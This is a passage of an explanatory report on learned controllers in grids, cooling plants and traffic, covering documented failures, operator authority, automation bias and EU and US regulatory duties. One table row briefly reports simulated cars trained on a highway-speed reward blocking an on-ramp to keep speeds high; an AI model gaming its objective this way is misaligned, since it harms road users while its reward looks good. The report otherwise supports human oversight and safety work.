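The records need little storage. A cooling controller with 62 inputs and 12 outputs produces about 25,000 numbers a day, or about 70 megabytes a year, when each output is logged both as proposed and as executed. Saving all ten networks after each daily retraining adds about 12 gigabytes. Assuring an outsider that nobody edited the files after an accident is harder. As a simple precaution, the operator can compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's records and send it to a third party that night. If anyone later changed the records, they would no longer match the fingerprint.

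## Documented failures and their causes

Confirmed public cases of a learned controller causing an accident or outage in a power grid, cooling plant, road network or factory are hard to find. The published accounts of the deployments on Interstate 24, in data centres and at Yokkaichi report none, though the cooling team describes smaller failures, such as networks that ignored their own setpoints and conflicting limits. Most of these accounts come from people who built, ran or sold the systems.

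For grids, AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, states that industry audits show no public case of an AI agent issuing destructive commands, but a company article is weak evidence. Reports on individual blackouts are more useful. One recent blackout involved conventional equipment. According to Power Magazine, a communication channel failed during routine troubleshooting at a Chilean substation on 25 February 2025. The failure switched off protection functions on both circuits of a major transmission line. The line tripped while carrying about 1,800 megawatts, and the national grid split in two within seconds.

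### Why so few cases are on record

Few plants use learned controllers, so even a fairly high accident rate could have gone unnoticed. If 20 plants had each run one for two years without a serious accident, the rate could still be as high as 0.075 accidents per plant per year by the three-over-*n* rule, or about one every 13 years at each plant.

Operators also report many problems in confidence. The *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) of NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids, contains a draft alert with questions for utilities about how they manage large computing loads. NERC planned to give the federal regulator only combined, anonymised answers and to protect confidential details about infrastructure. There are good security reasons for this, but it prevents outsiders from counting the incidents behind such a report.

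Public databases give an incomplete record of failures in learned controllers. The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting cases, and its criteria for including them are still developing. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents it then contained and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. They sorted the cases by intent, so their results don't show how many involved AI running physical equipment.

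A search for energy incidents can also return cases in which AI did not control anything. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*, an entry in an international incident monitor, describes AI computing whose rapidly changing electricity demand wore out batteries, generators and cooling units. The monitor lists energy among the affected industries and classes the event as an AI incident, with an AI-generated explanation. The AI was an electricity load, so the entry contains no evidence about learned controllers.

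Finally, an investigator may not look at the controller. If a chiller shuts down because its water is too cold, the maintenance log may contain only "low-temperature trip", and not which software chose the setpoint.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting gain

Adaptive controllers have a longer record. An engineer writes the control formula, and software adjusts some of its numbers while the system runs. In 1967 one of these controllers was involved in a fatal crash of the X-15, an American rocket plane. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

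The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its tail surfaces had almost no effect. Its controller therefore had to vary the gain, which is how far it moved the tail for a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. A low gain makes an aircraft sluggish, and a gain above some critical value makes it oscillate. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller searched for that critical value by raising the gain until a slight oscillation began, then lowering it whenever the oscillation passed a preset size.

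The adaptive control system on the third X-15 flew 65 times and worked well on most flights. NASA judged the plane superior to the two X-15s with fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. But the system relied on a small oscillation to detect when the gain was too high, and that oscillation could be missing or hidden even when it was.

One reason was slack in the mechanical linkages. Small movements of the control motors didn't reach the tail, so no oscillation appeared and the gain drifted past its critical value. A larger disturbance then took up the slack, and the controls briefly shook.

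Large commands caused a more serious problem. They drove the electronics to their limits, which hid the small oscillation, so the software kept raising the gain. The tail began to swing, and the swings grew until it was moving as fast as its actuators allowed. At that point the oscillation sustained itself. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so pitch commands could use up the movement needed for roll. On two flights this made the plane briefly uncontrollable in roll.

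*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the last flight, which Major Michael Adams piloted on 15 November 1967.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 00 s | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the plane's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
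| 3 min 18 s | Ground control says the plane is in "real good shape" |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The plane leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive controller starts swinging the tail at its maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The plane begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the tail's oscillation produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. The evidence suggests that Adams forgot to disengage the adaptive controller when he took manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and ground control for not aborting the flight when the warnings appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise cites electrical and instrument failures and design flaws in the pilot's interface.

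An earlier study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008), put more of the blame on the control design. The researchers simulated the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The original controller lost control of the simulated plane, while a modern adaptive design completed the flight. But the researchers had no flight recordings and worked from a transcript of the radio conversations. Their simulation shows that a fault of that kind was enough to cause a crash, but it doesn't show that the fault occurred.

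There is strong evidence that the adaptive controller helped destroy the plane, but weaker evidence that it helped cause the spin, which Adams reported 36 seconds before the tail began to oscillate.

### Stability proofs that left out fast dynamics

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how theorists tried to make adaptation safe. A method from 1958 adjusted each parameter in the direction that reduced the error, but it could become unstable if the adjustment lagged too far behind the measurement. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had rules with stability proofs, but the proofs assumed that the plant's equations had the right form and that only their numbers were unknown.

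A small example shows why this matters. Let $x$ be the difference in degrees between the air temperature in a duct and its target. Suppose that, with time in minutes,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+u,\qquad u=-kx,\qquad \frac{dk}{dt}=x^2$$

The controller's command is $u$ and its gain is $k$. Combining the first two equations gives $dx/dt=-(1+k)x$, so the temperature settles for any positive gain. The third equation is a standard adaptation rule for a fixed target. It raises the gain while there is an error. In the model the error soon vanishes, so the gain stops rising.

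Now suppose the command passes through a valve with two delays of about six seconds each, which the model leaves out. The loop is then stable only while the gain $k$ is below 24.2. Sensor noise keeps the measured error at about 0.1 degrees, so $x^2$ is about 0.01 and the gain rises by about 0.01 a minute. The gain never falls, because $x^2$ is never negative. If it starts at 5, it reaches 24.2 after about 32 hours. The temperature then begins to oscillate, which increases $x^2$ and makes the gain rise faster.

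Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the algorithms of the time each contained what they called infinite-gain operators, parts that can turn a small, bounded input into an output that grows without limit. In the example, a tenth of a degree of noise eventually drives the gain past any limit. Rohrs (1982) had concluded in his doctoral thesis that none of the algorithms could be used with confidence in practice. The evidence was mathematical rather than a record of accidents, and it caused years of argument. When a journal published Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because of the research the paper had prompted.

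One remedy is to cap the gain. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that limiting the adapted parameter keeps every signal bounded for a class of simple plants that includes Rohrs's example. A cap of 10 would stop the drift in the duct. Engineers still need a rough idea of the missing delays to choose the cap, because a cap of 30 would be too high to help. The proof guarantees only that the temperature stays within some bound, which may be wider than the operator wants.

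### Bursting after a quiet period

An adaptive controller can also run smoothly for a long time, break into oscillation and then recover by itself, which engineers call bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used algorithms for estimating a system's parameters can behave this way. Persistency of excitation means that the signals vary enough to reveal how the plant works.

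Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a simple case. The real plant and the controller's model of it are

$$y_{t+1}=\theta_0\,y_t+a+u_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_{t+1}=\hat\theta\,y_t+u_t$$

Here $y$ is the output, $u$ the command and $a$ a constant influence that the model leaves out. The controller estimates $\theta_0$ as $\hat\theta$ and chooses $u_t=y^*-\hat\theta y_t$, which would bring the output to its target $y^*$ if the model were right. Substituting this command into the real plant gives

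$$y_{t+1}=(\theta_0-\hat\theta)\,y_t+a+y^*$$

The output can stay exactly on target only if $\hat\theta=\theta_0+a/y^*$. The estimate is therefore wrong even when the output is on target, and steady readings don't reveal the error. A small disturbance would reveal it, because each step multiplies any deviation from the target by $\theta_0-\hat\theta$, which equals $-a/y^*$. The table uses $a=0.9$, from one of Åström's examples, and treats the estimate as fixed.

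| Target | Error in the estimate | Multiplier per step | Effect on a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | Dies out quickly |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Dies out slowly, alternating in sign |
| 0.8 | 1.125 | −1.125 | Grows, alternating in sign |

With a target of 0.8, the estimate drifts upwards while the output looks normal. Once the estimate's error passes about 1, each deviation is followed by a larger one of the opposite sign, and the output starts to swing. Large swings are informative because the constant $a$ matters little compared with them, so they bring the estimate back towards its true value. The oscillation then dies down, the readings become uninformative again, and the drift restarts.

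Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note that this kind of slow instability doesn't occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. A learned controller whose weights stay fixed after training therefore can't develop it, but one that keeps retraining on its own plant's data has a similar weakness. Because their setpoints never changed, the old cooling logs were uninformative in the same way as Åström's steady readings.

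Deliberately varying the commands helps in both cases. The cooling controller did this by occasionally taking exploratory actions. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the underlying dilemma to the 1960s, when the control theorist Feldbaum argued that a controller must probe a system to learn about it but also act cautiously enough to keep it stable. Operators can also set an alarm on the adapted parameters, since these may drift for hours before the output changes.

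### Two grid events without AI control

Conventional automatic controls can fail in similar ways. The two events below are comparisons, not AI failures.

On 16 August 2016, smoke and heat from the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused short circuits on major transmission lines. After one of these faults, solar plants stopped supplying nearly 1,200 megawatts, although the fault hadn't damaged them. Many of their inverters, which convert solar panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current, estimated the grid's frequency at below 57 hertz from a very short stretch of distorted voltage and disconnected immediately. The true frequency had stayed close to 60 hertz. Other inverters paused because the voltage had dropped below their threshold. A short delay would have kept the inverters that misread the frequency from disconnecting, because the false reading lasted only a moment.

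In northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line led to the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand from data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. Many data centres had backup systems that counted these dips and, after several in quick succession, switched the servers to on-site power until staff reconnected them by hand. The sudden loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, and operators had to bring it back down.

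The line equipment and the backup systems each operated on a reasonable rule, but together they removed as much demand as a large city uses. NERC says it has analysed many unexpected losses of computing load since 2022, and that planning studies had not predicted them. In a draft alert, it asks planners to collect the voltage and timing settings at which data centres disconnect and reconnect, and to include them in simulations. It also asks transmission owners to install fault recorders.

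A learned controller could cause the same kind of event if a supplier installed identical copies at hundreds of sites. Each copy might respond sensibly to a voltage dip by reducing its building's demand, but if they all did so within the same second, the grid would lose the combined load. Tests at a single site wouldn't reveal this.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The table groups these cases with failures from cooling trials and simulations. The last column gives the safeguard that would most likely have caught each failure.

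| Main cause | Case | Evidence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Simulated cars block an on-ramp to keep highway speeds high | Repeated experiments | Measure journey times as well as the reward |
| Model | Cooling networks ignore the setpoints | The team's own tests | Sensitivity tests before use |
| Model | Gain rises until neglected delays cause instability | Mathematics and simulation | A cap on the gain |
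| Model | Bursting | Mathematics and simulation | Varied commands and an alarm on parameter drift |
| Sensor | Two cooling-plant thermometers disagree | The team's own data; no known damage | An independent third measurement |
| Sensor | Solar inverters misread frequency during the Blue Cut Fire | Official investigation | A delay before disconnecting, tested on distorted voltages |
| Guard | Contradictory cooling limits rule out every action | The team's own account | An automatic check for contradictions |
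| Guard | Protection fails on both circuits of a Chilean line | Trade-press account | Backup protection on a separate communication channel |
| Interaction between controllers | X-15 pitch commands leave no tail movement for roll, on two flights | Flight recordings | Tail movement reserved for roll |
| Interaction between controllers | Virginia data centres disconnect together | Official investigation | Joint simulation of line and data-centre settings |
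| Human handover | The X-15's adaptive controller stays on after Adams takes manual control | Flight data and later analysis | Automatic disengagement |

Some of these cases could go in several rows. The X-15 crash, for example, also involved faulty instruments and a ground team that kept reassuring Adams after the warnings. The table lists automatic disengagement because it would probably have prevented the final oscillation, but aborting the flight at the first warning lights might have prevented the spin as well.

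The only failure in the table caused by a flawed objective comes from a simulation. Such failures may be rare in real plants, but they are also less likely to be investigated. An inverter that disconnects leaves a record at a known time, while a cooling controller that wastes 5 percent of its energy, or a signal controller that makes pedestrians wait too long, can run for years without setting off an alarm. Running the baseline controller on occasional days would reveal the wasted energy, but it would reveal the longer waits only if somebody measured them.

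## Operators' authority and legal requirements

Major Adams had the authority to disengage the X-15's adaptive controller but apparently forgot to do so. Operators of grids and cooling plants usually have similar authority over a learned controller. The value of that authority depends partly on what the controller does when operators aren't exercising it.

### Advice, approval and automatic control

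A learned controller can advise a person, who decides what to do and carries it out. It can also prepare a command and wait for approval, or act by itself until somebody stops it.

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The plant stays as it is | Google's first cooling system, and the first six months at Yokkaichi | A lot of work for staff |
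| Approval | The plant stays as it is | A grid assistant that would switch a line once the operator clicks "accept" | Approval can become a habit |
| Action unless stopped | The command takes effect | The Trane cooling plants and the Interstate 24 signs | The operator may notice too late |

European grid operators are exploring learned controllers that advise human operators through AI4REALNET, a research project with a budget of about €4 million that runs until March 2027. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and its partners include the French and Dutch-German transmission companies RTE and TenneT. *AINETUS*, a 2026 set of slides by Bessa, describes software that shows the operator a live view of the network, a history of events, warnings about risks, and suggestions to adopt or ignore. Another component tries to predict when the learned controller is about to fail, so the operator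 would know when to be most sceptical of it.

The project aims to go beyond advice. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report to the European Union, lists three levels of automation: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. The team has defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, including simulated cyberattacks and tests of operators' workload and trust. So far, the research has been on simulated networks. In early 2026, the team planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE that April, a step still far from connecting them to the French grid.

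In the Trane trials, by contrast, the learned controller ran the cooling plant unless an operator switched it off or a serious violation triggered an automatic return to the baseline. The automatic return was a good design because it needed nobody's permission, while learned control could resume only after a person decided that it was safe.

### Which grid operators let learned controllers act alone

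Published accounts from 2024 to 2026 describe transmission operators using learned software for advice. None of the accounts covered here shows an operator letting a learned controller run its network unaided. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of forecasts, insights and recommendations for staff. ISON (2024), a network of system operators, likewise describes research on AI as decision support. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports.

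Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, find that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. But they give one example of what they call closed-loop optimisation, in which software at the utility Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing. The software has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

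The Entergy case is hard to classify. The report describes crews replacing transformers before they fail, so there the system advises and people do the work, but it also says the system automatically reroutes power. It does not explain whether a learned model or a conventional switching scheme chooses the new route. Those would be very different levels of autonomy, and the number of outages prevented doesn't show which one applies.

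Learned control may also reach the grid through devices outside the control room. Stewart and colleagues describe plans by Itron, a meter manufacturer, to add AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Possible uses include adjusting local voltage. Operators could not watch each of those devices, so a utility would exercise its authority mostly by choosing their settings and changing them remotely.

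### The case for giving operators the final say

NERC said in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that human operators should have the final say. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, reports that the paper also recognises how complicated the grid has become. This complexity is a reason both to want help from software and to distrust it.

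A good argument for NERC's position is that operators know things that no sensor reports. If a field crew phones to say it is working beside a line, the operator will refuse to re-energise it, but a controller with no input for phone calls will treat the line as available. Operators are also answerable for the outcome, as Bessa points out in the slides, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for commands they could not refuse.

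Operators often cannot have the final say over every command, though, because many controllers act faster than a person can read. Even with slower controllers, checking each command can take up much of a shift. An operator who needs three minutes to check a proposed switching action, and receives one every five minutes, spends 36 minutes of each hour checking. Bessa describes control rooms as already fragmented across many screens, with operators under a growing mental load.

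People also check less carefully when software is usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. All of them had the same accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that pointed out events. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

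These were students in a laboratory, and trained grid operators might do much better. But the result suggests that when an assistant flags nearly every overload, operators may stop looking for the ones it misses. Experience can make the problem worse. Suppose one proposal in 200 is harmful, and an operator rejects 60 percent of the harmful proposals and 2 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the operator correctly rejects 30 and wrongly rejects 199. About 87 percent of the rejections are mistakes, so an operator who reviews their own record would reasonably decide to trust the software more, and would then let more of the harmful proposals through.

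Operators can also lose the skill to run the plant themselves. If a controller hands back control four times a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over less than once a year on average, and probably in unusual conditions. Limiting the controller to advice doesn't fully prevent this, because an operator who accepts suggestions for a year gets little practice at devising a plan. Scheduled days on the baseline controller help only if operators make real decisions then. If the baseline is automatic too, operators also need simulator exercises in which they run the plant by hand.

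### Authority over limits and modes

One reply to these difficulties is that operators can have the final say without judging each command. They can decide which equipment the controller may use, within what range, and under what conditions it must stop. Drayton Valley's operators do this when they set the range of chemical doses, and Tennessee's traffic staff do it when they lower the maximum speed for roadworks.

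On a grid, the operator might choose among three modes. In normal weather, the controller could adjust voltages by itself and propose changes to the network's layout. In a storm, it might still adjust voltages, but within a narrower range. When crews are working on the lines, it might only advise. An operator would make a few such choices in a shift, with time to think about each one, instead of approving hundreds of commands.

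This is a more realistic form of authority, but limits and modes cover only the situations that somebody foresaw. Operators also need to know which mode is active, as the X-15 crash shows, so the display should make it obvious.

Staff must also feel free to use their authority. The operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. That may have been sensible during a trial, but an operator who needs permission does not really have a veto. A plant should decide in advance who may stop the controller and assure those people that nobody will penalise them for stopping it unnecessarily.

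How much autonomy to allow should depend on what a wrong action could do. Stewart and colleagues recommend that utilities break each use of AI into its parts, work out the consequences of failure, and place the strongest engineering controls where those consequences are worst. A high-consequence function such as autonomous protection, which disconnects equipment to prevent damage, may need a fallback and a manual mode, while reports on customers' energy use can be more automated.

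One of their examples shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Some utilities use AI to detect fire risk near power lines, and may switch off the lines in response to its warnings. A missed warning could contribute to a wildfire, while a false one could cut power to a home with medical equipment. The same model, with the same error rate, would be much less dangerous if it only chose which lines to inspect next.

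NERC's rule therefore works best for actions that are rare, slow and serious, such as disconnecting a district to protect the rest of the grid when there are minutes to decide. For routine setpoints, people can probably exercise authority well only over limits and modes. Emergency protection that must act in a fraction of a second leaves no time for approval, so people have to exercise their authority when they design and test it.

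### What European law counts as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act puts its main requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists these systems, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

It is often unclear whether a learned controller is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

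The exception for optimisers can still leave an energy-saving controller subject to the rules if a bad setpoint could hurt somebody. The definition also mentions danger to property, but the exception mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear whether the rules cover an energy-saving controller that ruins a hall full of servers without hurting anyone.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the guidelines add the condition that the organisation using the system must be a "critical entity" designated under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. Operators don't have to tell suppliers about their designation, so a supplier may learn of its duties only from the contract.

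The table classifies the kinds of controller described in earlier sections, using the law and the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. It assumes that the operator is a critical entity. The classifications are interpretations, and the final guidelines or a court could reach different ones.

| Use of the learned system | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
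| Adjusting traffic lights | High-risk | The Commission lists this use |
| Changing speed-limit signs | Probably high-risk | It also acts directly on traffic |
| Forecasting electricity demand | Not high-risk | The Commission lists this use as outside the category |
| Cooling a data centre, with independent temperature protection | Probably not high-risk | It saves energy, and other equipment handles safety |
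| Dosing drinking water | Depends on the safeguards | A wrong dose could harm people if nothing else stops it |
| Holding the level in a chemical column | Outside this category | Annex III does not list chemical plants, though product-safety rules may apply |

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when the software supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not when it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because the software then only "enriches" the operator's decision. Many real tools support these decisions by detecting anomalies for an operator to check, so they fit both descriptions.

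The second example also assumes that the operator's check is effective. If operators accept almost every suggestion, an advisory tool has nearly as much influence as an automatic controller, yet the legal duties that apply to the controller may not apply to the tool. Separate protection, such as an independent trip that shuts off a dosing pump, deserves more legal credit than that kind of check because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. The draft guidelines reasonably give weight to safety functions that operate separately.

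According to the law firm Cooley, the 2026 amendment moved most of the requirements for controllers built into machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery rules, but the Commission still has to write the specific requirements. Manufacturers of machines with learned controllers therefore need to follow both sets of rules closely for now.

### The European duties and when they start

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. For safety components in products covered by Annex I of the Act, the date is 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to learned controllers in European infrastructure.

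A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are the intended users, the system must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. Whether daily retraining counts as a significant change is debatable. New weights might not count if the inputs, outputs and limits stay the same, but adding control of another pump probably would.

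Once the duties apply, people must be able to oversee the system effectively. The consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that they can understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These measures must be proportionate to the risk and the level of autonomy. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each command, so it is compatible with giving operators authority over the system's limits and modes.

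A stop button needs careful design in a plant that has to keep running. If an operator halts a controller that doses river water, the pump might keep running at its last setting while the river gets dirtier. A safe stop would hand the pump to a working baseline controller, or shut it down in a way that keeps untreated water out of the supply.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts its name to it, from the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it. Six months of logs is too little for a cooling plant, because an engineer who wants to compare this July's heatwave with last July's needs at least a year of records.

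The provider must report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives deadlines that run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Most others, including serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

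The word "irreversible", which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance on incidents, may exclude some major failures. An operator could argue that a six-hour blackout, though serious, was reversible because the power came back. If the blackout killed someone or seriously damaged property, the longer deadlines would apply instead.

Many operators of critical infrastructure may also report incidents under other rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that, under the draft guidance, sectors with equivalent reporting duties would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. The exemption in Article 73 refers to providers with such duties, so a software supplier with no equivalent duty of its own may still have to meet the two-day deadline, even if the grid company using its controller does not.

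Article 73 also bars a provider from investigating an incident by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it first informs the authorities. Routine retraining of a controller that keeps learning isn't an investigation, but it could destroy the same evidence overnight. The operator should save the version that was running and suspend retraining as soon as it suspects the controller contributed to an incident.

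### Grid rules and official guidance in the United States

Stewart and colleagues find no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity sector and expect standards to lag behind its use. The gap may be biggest for small utilities, which are less closely regulated than large ones, often buy software from outside suppliers, and have little power to demand changes to it.

Existing grid rules still apply when a learned controller issues commands. NERC's mandatory standards require certified people in the main real-time operating positions and require transmission operators to keep their networks reliable. In Europe, Regulation 2017/1485 requires transmission companies to keep their grids within security limits and prepare for the loss of individual components. A company can't excuse a violation because a neural network issued the command. But the rules mostly cover the state of the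 grid and the competence of its staff, and include little guidance on how to test a learned policy.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries have published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The principles are guidance, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills summarises the four principles for a company that operates power plants: understand AI, consider whether to use it, govern it, and build in oversight and fail-safe practices.

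For a specific project, such as monitoring a turbine, Wills advises plants to record which systems the project affects, what data it needs, what a failure could cause and how they will judge success. They should also establish whether the AI can influence control or only make recommendations. Staff need other sensors or operating information to check the AI's output, and a way to keep working when it fails. Wills also lists audit logs, monitoring for drift and safe operating thresholds as necessary. A plant with a sound runtime guard, independent sensors and a tested baseline controller would already have much of what Wills recommends.

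### New York's inventory of utilities' AI

Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI with an order of 17 September 2026. The order gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The regulator plans to compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

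The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which is broad enough to include learned controllers. However, the article mentions uses such as customer service, outage prediction, equipment inspection and drone images of vegetation. The regulator's list of risks is also broad. It includes hallucinations, biased algorithms and cyberattacks, as well as "functional brittleness", the risk that best describes a learned controller in unfamiliar weather.

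An inventory is a sensible start, since a regulator can't supervise systems it doesn't know about. It would be much more useful if it recorded whether each system can send commands, what equipment those commands reach, and what takes over when the system stops. Without that information, a chatbot and a voltage controller could look equally important on the list.

### Functional-safety standards

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 is not a law, but regulators, insurers and customers often expect companies to follow it or a related industry standard. Its part on software grades development techniques by safety level, and it does not recommend using AI to correct faults at the three highest levels. That entry predates modern reinforcement learning and covers a narrower use, so it is not a ban on learned control. But it shows that the standard was written with little expectation that safety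 software would change its own behaviour.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, directly addresses AI and functional safety. Its assessment covers how a system uses AI and how well existing safety methods suit the technology. AI that makes decisions inside a safety function needs the most scrutiny. AI outside the safety function needs less, provided it can't interfere with that function.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first and simplest class. The second needs extra methods to cover what those standards can't, and no known combination of methods is sufficient for the third. A small decision tree that software can check exhaustively probably belongs in the first class, but that would be much harder to argue for a large network that retrains every night.

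TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product as complying with it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Until companies have experience with it, the practical choice for most plants is to keep the learned controller outside the safety function. Engineers can then assess the safety function, such as an independent temperature trip, by established methods, though they still have to check that the controller doesn't trigger it more often than assumed in the safety calculation.

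### Meeting the duties without language

None of these requirements obliges a controller to explain itself in words. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure. Two other duties still presuppose some kind of explanation. Operators must be able to interpret the output, and a provider must investigate an incident and decide whether its system was a likely cause.

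An operator can't do much with a display that shows only "condenser setpoint 68 °F". The display could add that the usual range in this weather is 70 to 74 °F, that the controller predicts the change will save 12 kilowatts, and that the water flow is close to its limit. The operator would then know that the command is unusual, what it should achieve and what to watch. If power use hasn't fallen after 15 minutes, the operator has a reason to intervene.

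| Duty | Evidence that a controller without language can provide |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits | The range of conditions in its tests, with known failures marked |
| Notice anomalies | Forecasts beside actual readings, and alarms for unfamiliar conditions |
| Interpret its output | The usual range, the predicted effect and the nearest limit |
| Override or stop it | Regular handovers to the baseline, with the time each one took |
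| Avoid over-reliance | Staff results in simulator exercises that include bad commands |
| Investigate an incident | A rerun of the saved controller with the suspected input changed |

Exercises are particularly important because they test whether operators can resist over-relying on the controller, which reminders don't do. If trainers mix 20 bad recommendations into several hundred good ones and a crew accepts nine of the bad ones, managers shouldn't count on human approval as the plant's main protection. Engineers could then narrow the controller's limits or improve the display, and repeat the exercise.

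After an incident, rerunning the controller can show whether a suspect sensor contributed to the dangerous command. The investigator must also determine whether a safer command would have prevented the damage, which requires a plant model or a physical test. If a chiller had a broken valve, for example, the building might have overheated whatever setpoint the controller chose.
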